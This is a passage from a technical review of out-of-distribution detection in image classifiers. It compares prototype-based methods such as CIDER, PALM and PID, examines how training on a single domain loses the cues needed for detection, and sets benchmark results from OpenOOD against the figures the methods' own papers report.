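CIDER, DHE and SIREN represent each class by a single direction, which is a poor fit for a class with two distinct looks. Suppose the class "bus" contains exterior and interior photographs, and the network maps them to two directions 80° apart. The class mean then lies 40° from each, where there may be no bus features.

If every bus lies within 10° of one of the two directions, a detector with its prototype at the mean must accept everything within 50° of it to include every bus. An unfamiliar image at the mean has a cosine of 1 with the prototype, while a typical bus has only 0.77, so the detector ranks the image as more familiar than the bus. With one prototype for each look, the detector can lower its limit to 10° and flag that image. The accepted region is also smaller, which leaves less room for other unfamiliar inputs. On an ordinary sphere, a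 circle with a radius of 50° covers about 12 times the combined area of two circles with a radius of 10°, and the ratio grows with the number of dimensions.

Training can reduce the problem by drawing both looks towards the same prototype, but this does not always work. In *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024) found that after CIDER training on CIFAR-100, some familiar images still had a cosine similarity close to zero with their nearest prototype.

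Backgrounds can split a class in a similar way, as Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) describe in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. If most photographs of dogs show them on grass and a few on snow, the class mean lies close to the dogs on grass. A cat on grass can then have a higher cosine with it than a dog on snow. Their method, SPROD, splits such classes without retraining the network:

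1. Normalise all training features and compute one mean per class.
2. Assign every training image to the nearest mean. Within each class, group the images by the class they end up in, and compute the mean of each group.
3. Reassign each image to the nearest group mean of its own class, then recompute the group means.

SPROD scores an input by its distance to the nearest prototype, where each prototype is the mean of a group within a class. If the initial class means misclassify some dogs on snow as wolves, those dogs get their own prototype. On tests with misleading cues such as backgrounds, SPROD's average AUROC was 4.7 points higher than the next-best detector's, and its FPR95 was 9.3 points lower. The other detectors use different scores, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the classes.

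### PALM: several prototypes per class

PALM, the method that Lu and colleagues proposed, gives each class six prototypes and learns them along with the network. Like CIDER, it works with normalised embeddings from a projection head. Each training step has five parts:

1. Compare each image's embedding with the six prototypes of its own class, and compute a weight for each.
2. Set the smallest weight to zero, so that the image counts towards five prototypes.
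3. Move each prototype slightly towards the weighted sum of its images' embeddings, and rescale it to length one.
4. Compute a loss that draws images towards the prototypes of their own class and away from those of other classes.
5. Compute a second loss that draws prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart, then adjust the network to lower the sum of both losses.

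The weights start as e^(cosine/0.05). PALM then rescales them in three rounds so that every prototype of a class gets about the same total weight, and so does every image. Suppose image A has cosines of 0.9 and 0.7 with two prototypes, and image B has 0.8 and 0.7. Without balancing, the first prototype would get 98% of A's weight and 88% of B's. With complete balancing, it would get 73% of A's and 27% of B's.

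Balancing prevents all the images from being assigned to one prototype, but it works poorly for uneven classes. If 10% of a class's images have a rare look and each of the six prototypes must receive a sixth of the weight, the rare images can supply at most 60% of any prototype's weight. Common images must supply the rest, which pulls the prototype away from the rare ones.

The first loss is

L = −log [ Σ w e^(p·z/τ) over the prototypes of the image's class / Σ w e^(p·z/τ) over the prototypes of all classes ],

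where w is the weight of prototype p and τ is 0.1. For an image with equal weights and cosines of 0.9 and 0.2 with two prototypes of its class, the second prototype contributes less than 0.1% of the upper sum. The loss therefore hardly pulls the image towards it, and the two looks can stay apart. The second loss works against this to some extent by drawing prototypes of the same class together. Lu and colleagues found that leaving it out raised average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 28.02% to 33.77%.

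For detection, PALM discards the projection head and computes the Mahalanobis distance using the encoder's features. The prototypes therefore affect detection only through their influence on those features during training.

### What PALM achieved

Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 three times and compared the results with those from the CIDER paper. Average FPR95, in per cent, was:

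| OOD set | CIDER | PALM |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 23.67 | 3.31 |
| Places365 | 79.37 | 65.51 |
| LSUN | 22.04 | 10.63 |
| iSUN | 62.16 | 30.49 |
| Textures | 44.96 | 35.45 |
| Average | 46.45 | 31.34 |

Average AUROC rose from 87.60% to 93.02%. The choice of detection score explains little of this gain, because PALM's FPR95 in the main experiment was similar with kNN (30.23%) and the Mahalanobis distance (28.02%).

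It is less clear that the extra prototypes are the reason. CIFAR-10 has broader classes, such as bird and truck, than CIFAR-100, which has classes such as apple and tulip, so several prototypes should help at least as much there. But PALM's average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 14.96%, slightly worse than CIDER's 13.01%, and AUROC rose by only 0.3 points. The temperature τ also had a large effect. On CIFAR-100, changing τ from 0.1 to 0.05 raised FPR95 from 28.02% to 49.70%, and changing τ to 0.2 raised FPR95 to 52.88%. PALM did worse than CIDER at both of these new settings.

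The most direct evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who varied the number of prototypes per class. Detection was worse with a single prototype and improved as the number rose. However, the single-prototype model may also have been trained differently, because the loss that draws prototypes of the same class together needs at least two of them.

Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes (2025), in *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, found a smaller difference when they applied the same kNN score to publicly available CIDER and PALM models. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, average AUROC was 86.18% for CIDER and 87.76% for PALM. On near-OOD data, CIDER's 75.43% was below the 78.45% of an ordinary network with kNN, and PALM's 78.96% was only slightly above it. In Lu and colleagues' test with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, PALM's AUROC was 72.28%, below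 both CIDER (73.30%) and the softmax score of an ordinary network (76.30%).

### Adding and removing prototypes during training

PALM gives every class the same number of prototypes, however much its images vary. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PID, a method that keeps PALM's losses but changes the number of prototypes during training. PID adds prototypes from epoch 200 to 250 and removes them from epoch 250 to 300.

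To decide where to add one, PID measures how widely the images of each prototype spread around their mean, as an average squared distance. If this is more than twice the average for the class, PID splits the prototype in two along the direction in which its images vary most. To decide which prototypes to remove, it computes

B = (1 − cosine with the nearest prototype of another class) / (1 − cosine with the nearest prototype of the same class)

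and removes those with a B below 2.5. A prototype with cosines of 0.5 and 0.9 has a B of 5 and stays. One with cosines of 0.5 and 0.6 has a B of 1.25 and goes.

The removal rule penalises a prototype for being far from the others in its class, but a prototype that represents a distinct look would be far from them. In the bus example, the two prototypes are 80° apart, so the denominator is 0.83. Even if the nearest other class pointed in the opposite direction, B would be only 2.4. PID would mark both prototypes for removal unless each had another bus prototype close by.

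On CIFAR-100, the total number of prototypes rose to 726 and then fell to 168, fewer than two per class on average. If every class kept at least one, then 32 or more of the 100 classes ended up with exactly one.

### Choosing the number before training

In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) choose the number of prototypes for each class in advance, in response to a fault they found in PALM. When they trained a PALM network on CIFAR-100, 55 of the 600 prototypes had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with a prototype of another class. The two classes often looked similar, such as leopard and tiger or rose and tulip.

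Their method, APM, takes features of the training images from DINOv2, a separate pretrained image model. For each class it fits mixtures of different numbers of Gaussians and picks the number with the lowest Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = N ln n − 2 ln L,

where N is the number of parameters in the mixture, n the number of images in the class and L the likelihood of their features. More Gaussians always allow a better fit, but each parameter adds ln n to the criterion. With the 500 training images of a CIFAR-100 class, ln n is 6.2. In 100 dimensions, an extra Gaussian with a separate variance for each dimension has 201 parameters, so it has to raise ln L by about 625 to be worth adding.

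APM then trains in much the same way as PALM, with the chosen numbers of prototypes. After training, no two prototypes from different classes had a cosine similarity above 0.99, though the closest pair reached 0.987. The full method, APEX, also changes the detection score. It still measures the Mahalanobis distance to a single mean per class, but divides it by a factor that is larger for classes whose prototypes lie close to their own images and far from other classes.

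Both of the 2026 papers come from the same group and use the same test as PALM, with a ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 and five OOD sets. The averages, in per cent, were:

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PALM, three runs by Lu and colleagues | 31.34 ± 3.88 | 93.02 ± 1.08 |
| PALM, as reported in both 2026 papers | 33.41 | 92.47 |
| APM | 30.10 ± 1.29 | 92.60 ± 0.58 |
| APEX | 29.32 ± 1.37 | 92.91 ± 0.52 |
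| PID | 25.27 ± 1.43 | 93.93 ± 0.53 |

Given the variation between runs, APM and APEX are no better than the original PALM runs. A control experiment also casts doubt on the reason for APM's small gain. When Peng, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the chosen numbers of prototypes among the classes, so that most classes got a number meant for another, FPR95 was 30.81% instead of 30.10%. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.29 points, though they conclude that matching the number to the class is essential.

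PID's gain is larger but depends on one threshold value. PID splits a prototype when the spread is more than 2.0 times the class average. FPR95 is 25.27% with that factor, but 36.70% with 1.9 and 38.56% with 2.1. At all five of the other values that Peng, Yu and colleagues tried, PID did no better than the PALM result in their paper. A real benefit from adapting to each class should not depend on one exact value, so the best result may owe much to chance or to tuning on the test data.

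The ablation raises a similar doubt. When PID neither adds nor removes prototypes, it should behave much like PALM, but its FPR95 was 43.04%, almost ten points worse than PALM's. On the hardest near-OOD test, which used CIFAR-10 images as the unfamiliar data, PID's AUROC was 67.71%, also worse than PALM's.

### Prototypes in several layers

An image can also differ from the known classes in ways that the last layer's features no longer capture, such as texture. *Prototype Fusion* addresses this by keeping one prototype per class at each of the last three stages of a trained network. At each stage, it averages every channel over all positions in the image and normalises the resulting vector. Each class prototype is the normalised mean of the vectors from that class. For a test image, the method finds the largest cosine similarity to any prototype at each stage and averages the three values.

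Suppose an unfamiliar image has largest cosines of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, from the earliest stage to the last, and a familiar one has 0.95 at every stage. The last stage alone cannot separate them, but their averages across the stages differ (0.82 and 0.95).

The method needs no training and only a modest number of labelled images. With 5% to 10% of the training data, it already performed well on all three familiar datasets. AUROC, in per cent, was:

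| Network and familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Softmax | Prototype Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.60 | 98.94 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.76 | 87.94 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 72.92 | 95.52 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.62 | 74.47 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Textures | 74.78 | 96.08 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Places | 77.48 | 77.68 |

The large gains are on house numbers and textures, which differ from the familiar images in simple visual patterns. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both contain small photographs of objects, so the earlier stages offer little to tell them apart, and the method did slightly worse than softmax. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it did much worse on CIFAR-10 images, at 67.57% against 75.72% for softmax.

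Adding layers does not solve the problem of a class with two distinct appearances, because each layer still has a single mean per class. Combining multiple layers with multiple prototypes per class might help most in the earlier layers. When Sehwag and colleagues clustered unlabelled training features, using more clusters improved detection in the first three blocks of the network but worsened it in the last. They therefore used a single cluster for the whole dataset.

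### The cost of more prototypes

Extra prototypes take little storage, since PALM's 600 add only about 1% to the size of the network. A greater risk is accepting more unfamiliar inputs. Adding a prototype while keeping the existing ones never lowers an input's largest cosine similarity to any prototype, so at a fixed threshold the detector accepts at least as many unfamiliar inputs as before. The extra prototype helps only if it raises the scores of familiar images enough to allow a stricter threshold.

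That happens in the bus example, where replacing the mean with two prototypes raises the cosine of a typical bus from 0.77 to nearly 1. If all buses lay within 10° of one direction, a second prototype could raise their scores only slightly. In the related task of anomaly detection, *Dual Prototype-Conditioned Diffusion Model for Scalable Multi-Class Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that going from 8 to 20 prototypes for local patterns made results slightly worse.

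Splitting a class also leaves fewer images for each prototype, which makes its direction less certain. Suppose each image in a visual subgroup lies 37° from the subgroup's true direction, and the deviations are random. The mean of 16 such images is off by about 11°, and the mean of four by about 21°. For this reason, *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) keeps a single mean of 16 images for each class and suggests several means only for classes with clear visual subgroups.

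The kNN score can handle several clusters per class without any prototypes if k is small enough. Suppose "bus" has 500 training images, 250 for each look. With k = 50, a bus's fiftieth neighbour is close by, while an image midway between the two looks has no bus within 30°. But CIDER uses k = 300 for CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class. A bus has only 250 neighbours with the same look, so its 300th neighbour may be 80° away. All 500 buses are about 40° from the midpoint, so kNN would score the midpoint as more in-distribution than a real bus, the same mistake a single prototype makes.

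The size of k also matters in Müller and Hein's ImageNet comparison, where one reference vector per class did better than kNN. They used a k of 1,000, which is more than half the number of training images per class, so kNN could not have accounted for a class split equally between two looks. The comparison therefore does not show that one prototype is enough for such classes.

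## When do unfamiliar inputs land on a known class?

More prototypes or a smaller k can help only if unfamiliar images have different features from familiar ones. If the network gives a familiar and an unfamiliar image the same features, any score computed from those features is the same for both. Li and colleagues call such errors irreducible, because no choice of distance measure can remove them.

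Suppose 40% of the unfamiliar images have features distributed exactly like those of familiar images. A threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images also accepts 95% of these, so FPR95 is at least 38%. Even if the detector ranks the other 60% perfectly, AUROC is at most 80%, because it does no better than chance on these images.

### How training discards a cue

Suppose a network learns to tell pointed leaves from round ones, and two numbers, shape and colour, describe each image. Shape is 1 for pointed leaves and −1 for round ones. Colour is 0 for the average green of the training images. It varies slightly from leaf to leaf, in the same way for both kinds. A purple plastic leaf has a colour of 5.

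The network computes the feature (a·shape, b·colour). Raising a separates the classes and lowers the loss. Colour is unrelated to the label, so raising b does not help, and weight decay shrinks it towards zero. With a = 6 and b = 0, a green pointed leaf and the purple pointed one both get the feature (6,0). The purple leaf therefore has a cosine of 1 with the class prototype and a distance of zero to the features of the training images of pointed leaves.

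In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to any network that keeps only the information its labels require. They start from the information bottleneck, an idealised training objective that rewards a feature for predicting the label and penalises it for carrying any other information about the image. If colour is independent of the cues that determine the label, the best feature under this objective contains no information about colour. In their example, such a network would classify Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur.

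The proof covers only the ideal case, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not compress so fully. It also measures information only over the training images. Without contradicting the theorem, a network could give every shade of green the same feature and still react strongly to purple, which it never saw in training. Training doesn't reward the network for keeping the cue, but only experiments can show how much of it disappears.

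### Models trained in one visual domain

The loss should be worst when all the known classes share a general appearance. In a set of colon-tissue images, every class consists of microscope pictures with the same stain. A cue for "microscope picture" doesn't help tell these classes apart, although it would separate all of them from a photograph of a house number. ImageNet's classes differ in setting and texture, so a network needs more of these general cues to classify them.

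Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, call the problem Domain-Sensitivity Collapse. They split each feature into a part inside the class subspace (the few directions in which training features vary most) and a part at right angles to it. If training removes nearly all the variation within each of C classes, nearly all the remaining variance lies in the C − 1 directions spanned by the centred class means. With six classes and 2,048 coordinates, that leaves 2,043 directions in which training features hardly differ.

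The effective rank counts how many directions the features really use:

r = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the total variance in the i-th principal direction. Three directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 3. If one of them holds 98% of the variance and the others 1% each, it is only 1.12.

Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on about two thirds of the classes in each of eight single-domain datasets. The unfamiliar images came from eight other sets, including handwritten digits, scenery and chest X-rays. FPR95 here is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged, as OpenOOD defines it.

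| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | FPR95, Mahalanobis (%) | FPR95, kNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon (tissue slides) | 6 | 5.2 | 12.67 | 13.26 |
| Fashion (grey clothing photographs) | 7 | 6.2 | 6.34 | 14.88 |
| Food (dishes) | 67 | 65.3 | 52.22 | 62.75 |
| Tissue (kidney microscopy) | 5 | 5.3 | 3.65 | 31.54 |
| Yoga (poses) | 4 | 4.5 | 30.17 | 33.91 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 7 | 8.1 | 13.69 | 31.37 |
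| Garbage (waste items) | 6 | 79.0 | 14.49 | 31.77 |
| Rock (minerals) | 5 | 307.9 | 46.54 | 60.39 |

In the first six datasets the effective rank is close to the number of classes, which Yang and colleagues classify as severe collapse. Garbage and Rock, whose images vary much more within each class, count as mild cases.

Effective rank does not predict these failures. Rock has by far the highest rank and some of the worst results, while Tissue has one of the lowest ranks and the best Mahalanobis result. Rock may be a special case, because it has only about 1,250 training images and the network classifies 67% of its test images correctly. Still, neural collapse would bring the effective rank close to the number of classes on any dataset, however varied, so a low rank alone does not show that a network has lost its domain cues.

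A before-and-after comparison gives better evidence that training is the cause. Yang and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to the unchanged features of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model trained without labels on varied images, and got an average FPR95 of 1.09% on other domains. After they fine-tuned the model on the single-domain datasets, this rose to 22.30%. The architecture and starting weights were the same, so fine-tuning must have weakened cues that the model already had.

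### What the theorem requires

Yang and colleagues prove a bound showing that familiar and unfamiliar images must have similar kNN scores if the features of both groups lie almost entirely within the class subspace and land in similar places there.

But similar scores can still be easy to separate. Suppose all the familiar features of a class coincide, and the unfamiliar ones lie 0.1 away from that point, at a right angle to the class subspace. The distance to the nearest neighbours is then 0 for every familiar image and 0.1 for every unfamiliar one, so AUROC is 100%.

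This example also violates the published bound, which allows a gap of at most 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. The proof replaces a term proportional to the length outside the subspace with one proportional to the squared length, which is smaller when the length is small. The corrected theorem still explains how kNN can fail, but it does not determine how high FPR95 will be.

A related result covers the softmax and energy scores, with the added condition that the classifier's weight vectors lie almost entirely in the class subspace, as they do under neural collapse. The part of a feature outside that subspace then has almost no effect on the logits. This fits the averages over the eight datasets, where FPR95 was 50.5% for softmax and 52.3% for energy, compared with 35.0% for kNN and 22.5% for Mahalanobis.

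### When whitening can help

Whitening rescales features so that they vary equally in every direction. Like the Mahalanobis distance, it magnifies directions that training has nearly suppressed. It can therefore recover the colour of the purple leaf if b is small, but not if b is exactly zero.

Suppose b is 0.01 and the colours of the training leaves have a standard deviation of 0.1. The second coordinate of the feature then has a standard deviation of 0.001, and its value for the purple leaf is 0.05. This distance is negligible for kNN, but it is 50 standard deviations, so it adds 2,500 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. If the detector adds a constant of 0.001 to every variance, as Kim and Yoon's did, the purple leaf's colour adds only about 2.5, which ordinary variation in other directions can easily mask. If b is zero, the colour adds nothing.

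Yang and colleagues conclude that whitening cannot help when familiar and unfamiliar images both have almost nothing outside the class subspace, provided that what remains is small compared with the added constant. Their measurements suggest that the networks often kept more than this. In 38 of the 40 ordinary training runs, unfamiliar images had more of their feature outside the class subspace than familiar ones. On Tissue, the Mahalanobis distance reduced FPR95 from kNN's 31.54% to 3.65%, so most of the useful signal remained in weak directions. On Food, its FPR95 was still 52.22%, and whitening with the overall covariance gave almost the same result.

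However, magnifying weak directions does not always help. If unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones mainly in directions where the familiar ones already vary a lot, whitening shrinks the difference. More generally, Li and colleagues point out that the best distance measure depends on the unfamiliar data, which a detector's designer usually does not have.

### Teaching the network to keep the cue

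To preserve cues that the labels do not require, Yang and colleagues propose Teacher-Guided Training (TGT), which uses DINOv2 as the teacher:

1. Compute the DINOv2 feature of every training image and the mean for each class. DINOv2 itself stays unchanged.
2. Subtract the overall mean from each feature and remove the part that lies in the directions separating the class means. The remainder describes differences within a class, such as lighting or staining.
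3. Add a small network that predicts this remainder from the classifier's own feature. The extra loss is 1 minus the cosine between the prediction and the remainder.
4. Train the classifier on the sum of this loss and cross-entropy, then discard DINOv2 and the small network.

The classifier can lower the extra loss only if its features keep information about differences within classes. Since all the training images come from one domain, keeping this information helps with other domains only if the features that encode it also respond to images from those domains.

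For ResNet-50, the average FPR95 values over the eight datasets were as follows, in per cent:

| Score | Other domains, ordinary | Other domains, TGT | Unseen classes, ordinary | Unseen classes, TGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 50.5 | 42.2 | 71.2 | 66.7 |
| Energy | 52.3 | 41.7 | 72.3 | 67.5 |
| kNN | 35.0 | 22.7 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 22.5 | 15.6 | 68.4 | 63.2 |

These averages come from the paper's results for each dataset and differ in places from its abstract, which reports gains on other domains of 12.87 points for kNN and 11.61 for Mahalanobis. Averaging the individual results gives 12.3 and 6.9 points.

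TGT's effect also varies widely. It cut the FPR95 of kNN from 31.37% to 4.73% on EuroSAT, but raised that of the energy score from 15.78% to 53.68% on Fashion. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to a higher effective rank, but on Yoga the rank rose from 4.5 to 47.0 while the Mahalanobis result became slightly worse. The new directions help only if unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones along them. Classification accuracy rose or hardly changed on seven datasets and fell by four points on Yoga.

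When the classifier was also a DINOv2 model, TGT made little difference, lowering kNN's FPR95 from 31.87% to 29.99%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a teacher with the same starting weights as the classifier adds little. Alternatively, the extra loss may not stop fine-tuning from erasing cues that matter only outside the training domain.

### The teacher fails in the opposite way

DINOv2 cannot simply replace the trained classifier. With the Mahalanobis distance, its FPR95 was 1.09% on other domains but 81.21% on unseen classes from the same domain. On Colon, FPR95 was 100% and AUROC was 28.6%, so the detector usually ranked unseen tissue types as more familiar than the known ones. General features make it easy to tell tissue slides from other images, but they separate tissue types less well than features from a network trained for that task.

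Using both models means that no single feature has to capture all the cues. Yang and colleagues (2025) first apply a domain filter, which flags any image whose kNN distance in DINOv2's feature space is larger than that of 99% of the training images. A detector on the trained classifier then checks the rest. Adding the filter to a ResNet-50 with kNN lowered the average FPR95 over ten datasets from 25.8% to 2.5% on other domains, but it stayed at about 64% on unseen classes.

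The filter did far better than TGT on Food, with a kNN FPR95 of 2.3% compared with 50.5%. But it requires running DINOv2 on every image, and unusual training images can weaken it. On Rock, outliers such as a picture of a marble countertop raised the filter's threshold so far that FPR95 was still 52.5%. Setting the threshold at 98% of the training images instead of 99% lowered FPR95 to 27.9%.

Contrastive training improved detection on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but did not solve the problem. In the 2026 tests, Yang and colleagues found that it raised kNN's FPR95 on other domains from 34.98% to 44.39%, but lowered the rate on unseen classes from 70.28% to 64.68%. Pulling images of the same class together does no more than cross-entropy to make the network keep a cue that all the classes share. The comparison may understate the benefit of contrastive training, since in the 2025 experiments the contrastive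 networks started from scratch and the cross-entropy ones from pretrained weights.

### Do compact classes help or hurt?

Several methods, including CIDER, improve detection by making classes more compact, even though compact classes should be bad for detection if the loss of within-class variation hides unfamiliar images.

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that normalising features during training made neural collapse occur earlier and improved detection. They scored inputs by their density under Gaussians fitted to the normalised features. Normalisation could also have helped in other ways, and they did not claim that collapse was the only mechanism. In their 2023 paper, Haas and colleagues wrote that the connection was unclear and that their newer score, the feature norm, does not need collapse.

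In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared two parts of the same network, the encoder and the two-layer projector that follows it. The encoder is trained with an extra loss that resists collapse by pushing each normalised feature away from its nearest neighbour. To encourage collapse, the projector has fixed weights based on equally spaced directions and normalises its output. They measured collapse with NC1, which compares the variation within classes with the variation between them, so a low value means strong collapse.

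The familiar data was ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the detection score was energy. FPR95 is again the share of unfamiliar images accepted. Transfer error is the error rate of a new classifier trained on the frozen features to recognise the classes in the unfamiliar datasets.

| Network | Part | NC1 | FPR95 (%) | Transfer error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.175 | 87.62 | 41.85 |
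| VGG17 | Projector | 0.393 | 65.10 | 66.36 |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 1.762 | 86.17 | 47.72 |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 0.341 | 69.70 | 63.08 |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.769 | 90.89 | 52.63 |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.748 | 83.16 | 63.53 |

In all three networks, the more collapsed part, the projector, was better for detection and worse for transfer. Its features made the new classes harder to tell from one another but easier to tell from the known ones. Features can therefore lose information about new classes without mapping them onto a known class.

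Collapse cannot be the whole explanation, though. A VGG17 with a one-layer projector had an NC1 of 0.375, about the same as with a two-layer projector, but its FPR95 was 87.37%, compared with 65.10% for the two-layer version. The full method produced slightly less collapse than an ordinary ViT-Tiny but still lowered FPR95 from 90.17% to 83.16%. Removing only the normalisation from VGG17's projector raised NC1 from 0.393 to 0.579 and FPR95 from 65.10% to 68.93%. This comparison is cleaner than one between layers, and it shows a much smaller effect.

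Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reached the opposite conclusion using center loss, which draws features towards their class means. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, combined features from an early and a late layer, and computed a Mahalanobis distance, a cosine and the prediction entropy. A small network, trained with house numbers and noise as unfamiliar examples, combined these into one score. Average AUROC was 93.66% with center loss and 94.83% without it.

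This difference of 1.2 points comes from a single run of each version. Over five runs with center loss, the standard deviation was 0.85 points and the best run reached 94.48%, so chance could explain the gap. Zhang and Xiang's results on CIFAR-100 agree with Ray's, as the AUROC of the largest cosine was almost three points lower after training with center loss. The ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them rose from 2.5 to 7.5, so the gaps grew relative to the clusters, which counts against Ray's suggestion that center loss squeezes the space between classes.

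| Work | Familiar data | Features | Score | More compact classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haas and colleagues | A 2021 uncertainty benchmark | Normalised, last layer | Gaussian density | Better, but normalisation also changed |
| Harun and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | Encoder and projector | Energy | Better, with exceptions |
| Ray | CIFAR-10 | Two layers combined | Learned mixture of three scores | Slightly worse, in one run |
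| Yang and colleagues | Eight single-domain datasets | Last layer | Several | No consistent relation to effective rank |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because detection depends on where unfamiliar images land as well as on how tightly familiar ones cluster. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means 2 apart, AUROC is 92%. If training halves both standard deviations and leaves the means unchanged, AUROC rises to 99.8%. If it also shrinks the gap between the means to 0.5, AUROC falls to 76%.

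NC1 and effective rank describe only the familiar images, so they cannot distinguish these two outcomes. Ben Ammar and colleagues found the favourable one on CIFAR-10, where unfamiliar data lay at nearly a right angle to the known classes. The unfavourable one is more likely for a network trained on a single domain, because it could learn its labels without the cues that distinguish that domain from others.

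### Checks before deployment

A first test is to run the detector on images from clearly different domains and compare it with a frozen general model such as DINOv2. For the colon classifier in the 2025 paper, the softmax score had an FPR95 of 53.0% on other domains, while kNN on DINOv2's features had 0.0%. A gap this large means the images are easy to tell apart, but the classifier or its score fails to separate them.

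The same test cannot reveal problems with new classes from the same domain. Finding those requires holding some classes out of training and repeating the test over several splits. With the softmax score on Colon, FPR95 averaged 59% over five splits, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so a detector can look good or useless depending on which classes are held out.

If the detector fails either test, the developer can check whether the features still contain the missing cue. This involves training a small classifier on the frozen features to separate familiar images from examples of the unfamiliar ones, then testing it on new images from both groups. In the leaf example, this classifier would succeed with b = 0.01 and fail with b = 0. If it succeeds, a better score might work, though a detector built without unfamiliar examples may use the wrong direction in feature space. *Decodable but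 Not Detectable* (2026) measures the gap between detectors with and without access to unfamiliar data. If the small classifier fails even with plenty of examples, changing the distance measure is unlikely to help.

Repeating the test on earlier layers can show where the cue disappears. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) proposed using an earlier layer because unfamiliar inputs can overlap with known classes in the last one. If an earlier layer still contains the cue, a detector can use that layer without retraining the network. Otherwise, the options are a separate model, as in the domain filter, or training the network to preserve the cue.

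An image can also land on a known class because it belongs to one, so the test data needs checking. *Decodable but Not Detectable* found that one benchmark's unfamiliar set included a training class. Correcting the mistake raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

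## How well do these methods do in independent tests?

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced a method and also chose the baselines and test sets. OpenOOD v1.5, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2023, compares about 40 methods under the same rules. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, they trained a ResNet-18 three times with each method. For ImageNet-1K, they used a ResNet-50 and a single run, with a public pretrained network for post-hoc detectors and either published weights or 30 epochs of fine-tuning for training methods. They tuned each detector on validation images whose classes do not appear in the unfamiliar test data.

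The table gives AUROC in per cent. The ELogitNorm row comes from Ding and colleagues, who proposed that method and followed the same protocol.

| Training | Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Softmax | 88.03 | 90.73 | 80.27 | 77.76 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Cross-entropy | kNN | 90.64 | 92.96 | 80.18 | 82.40 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
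| LogitNorm | Softmax | 92.33 | 96.74 | 78.47 | 81.53 | 74.62 | 91.54 |
| ELogitNorm | Softmax | 92.89 | 96.68 | 79.68 | 84.51 | 76.88 | 93.19 |
| CIDER | kNN | 90.71 | 94.71 | 73.10 | 80.49 | 68.97 | 92.18 |

Compared with softmax on an ordinary network, all three training methods improved far-OOD detection on every dataset, by 3 to 8 points. On near-OOD data, they helped only on CIFAR-10, except that ELogitNorm gained 0.9 points on ImageNet-1K. CIDER, which gathers each class around a prototype and spreads the prototypes apart, lost about 7 points on near-OOD data for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K.

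Much of CIDER's far-OOD gain comes from its detection score. On ImageNet-1K, CIDER beats an ordinary network with softmax scoring by 7 points, but switching the ordinary network to kNN scoring gains 5 of those points. Compared with an ordinary network using kNN, CIDER scored about 2 points higher on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K and about 2 points lower for CIFAR-100. On near-OOD data, it scored 0.1 points higher for CIFAR-10, 7 points lower for CIFAR-100 and 2 points lower for ImageNet-1K.

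A careless implementation is an unlikely explanation, because two of CIDER's four authors also worked on OpenOOD. The size of the performance drop on CIFAR-100 varies between tests, but neither Kasarla and colleagues nor Abrahao found a near-OOD gain over ordinary training.

The best ImageNet-1K results in OpenOOD did not involve normalisation. ASH, a post-hoc method that removes the smallest feature values and rescales the rest, reached an AUROC of 78.17% on near-OOD and 95.74% on far-OOD data. Training the network with AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each image, raised these figures to 82.16% and 96.05%. But ASH's performance depends heavily on the architecture. With Swin-T, a small vision transformer, *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 45.37% for ASH, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

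### Which near-OOD data cause the losses

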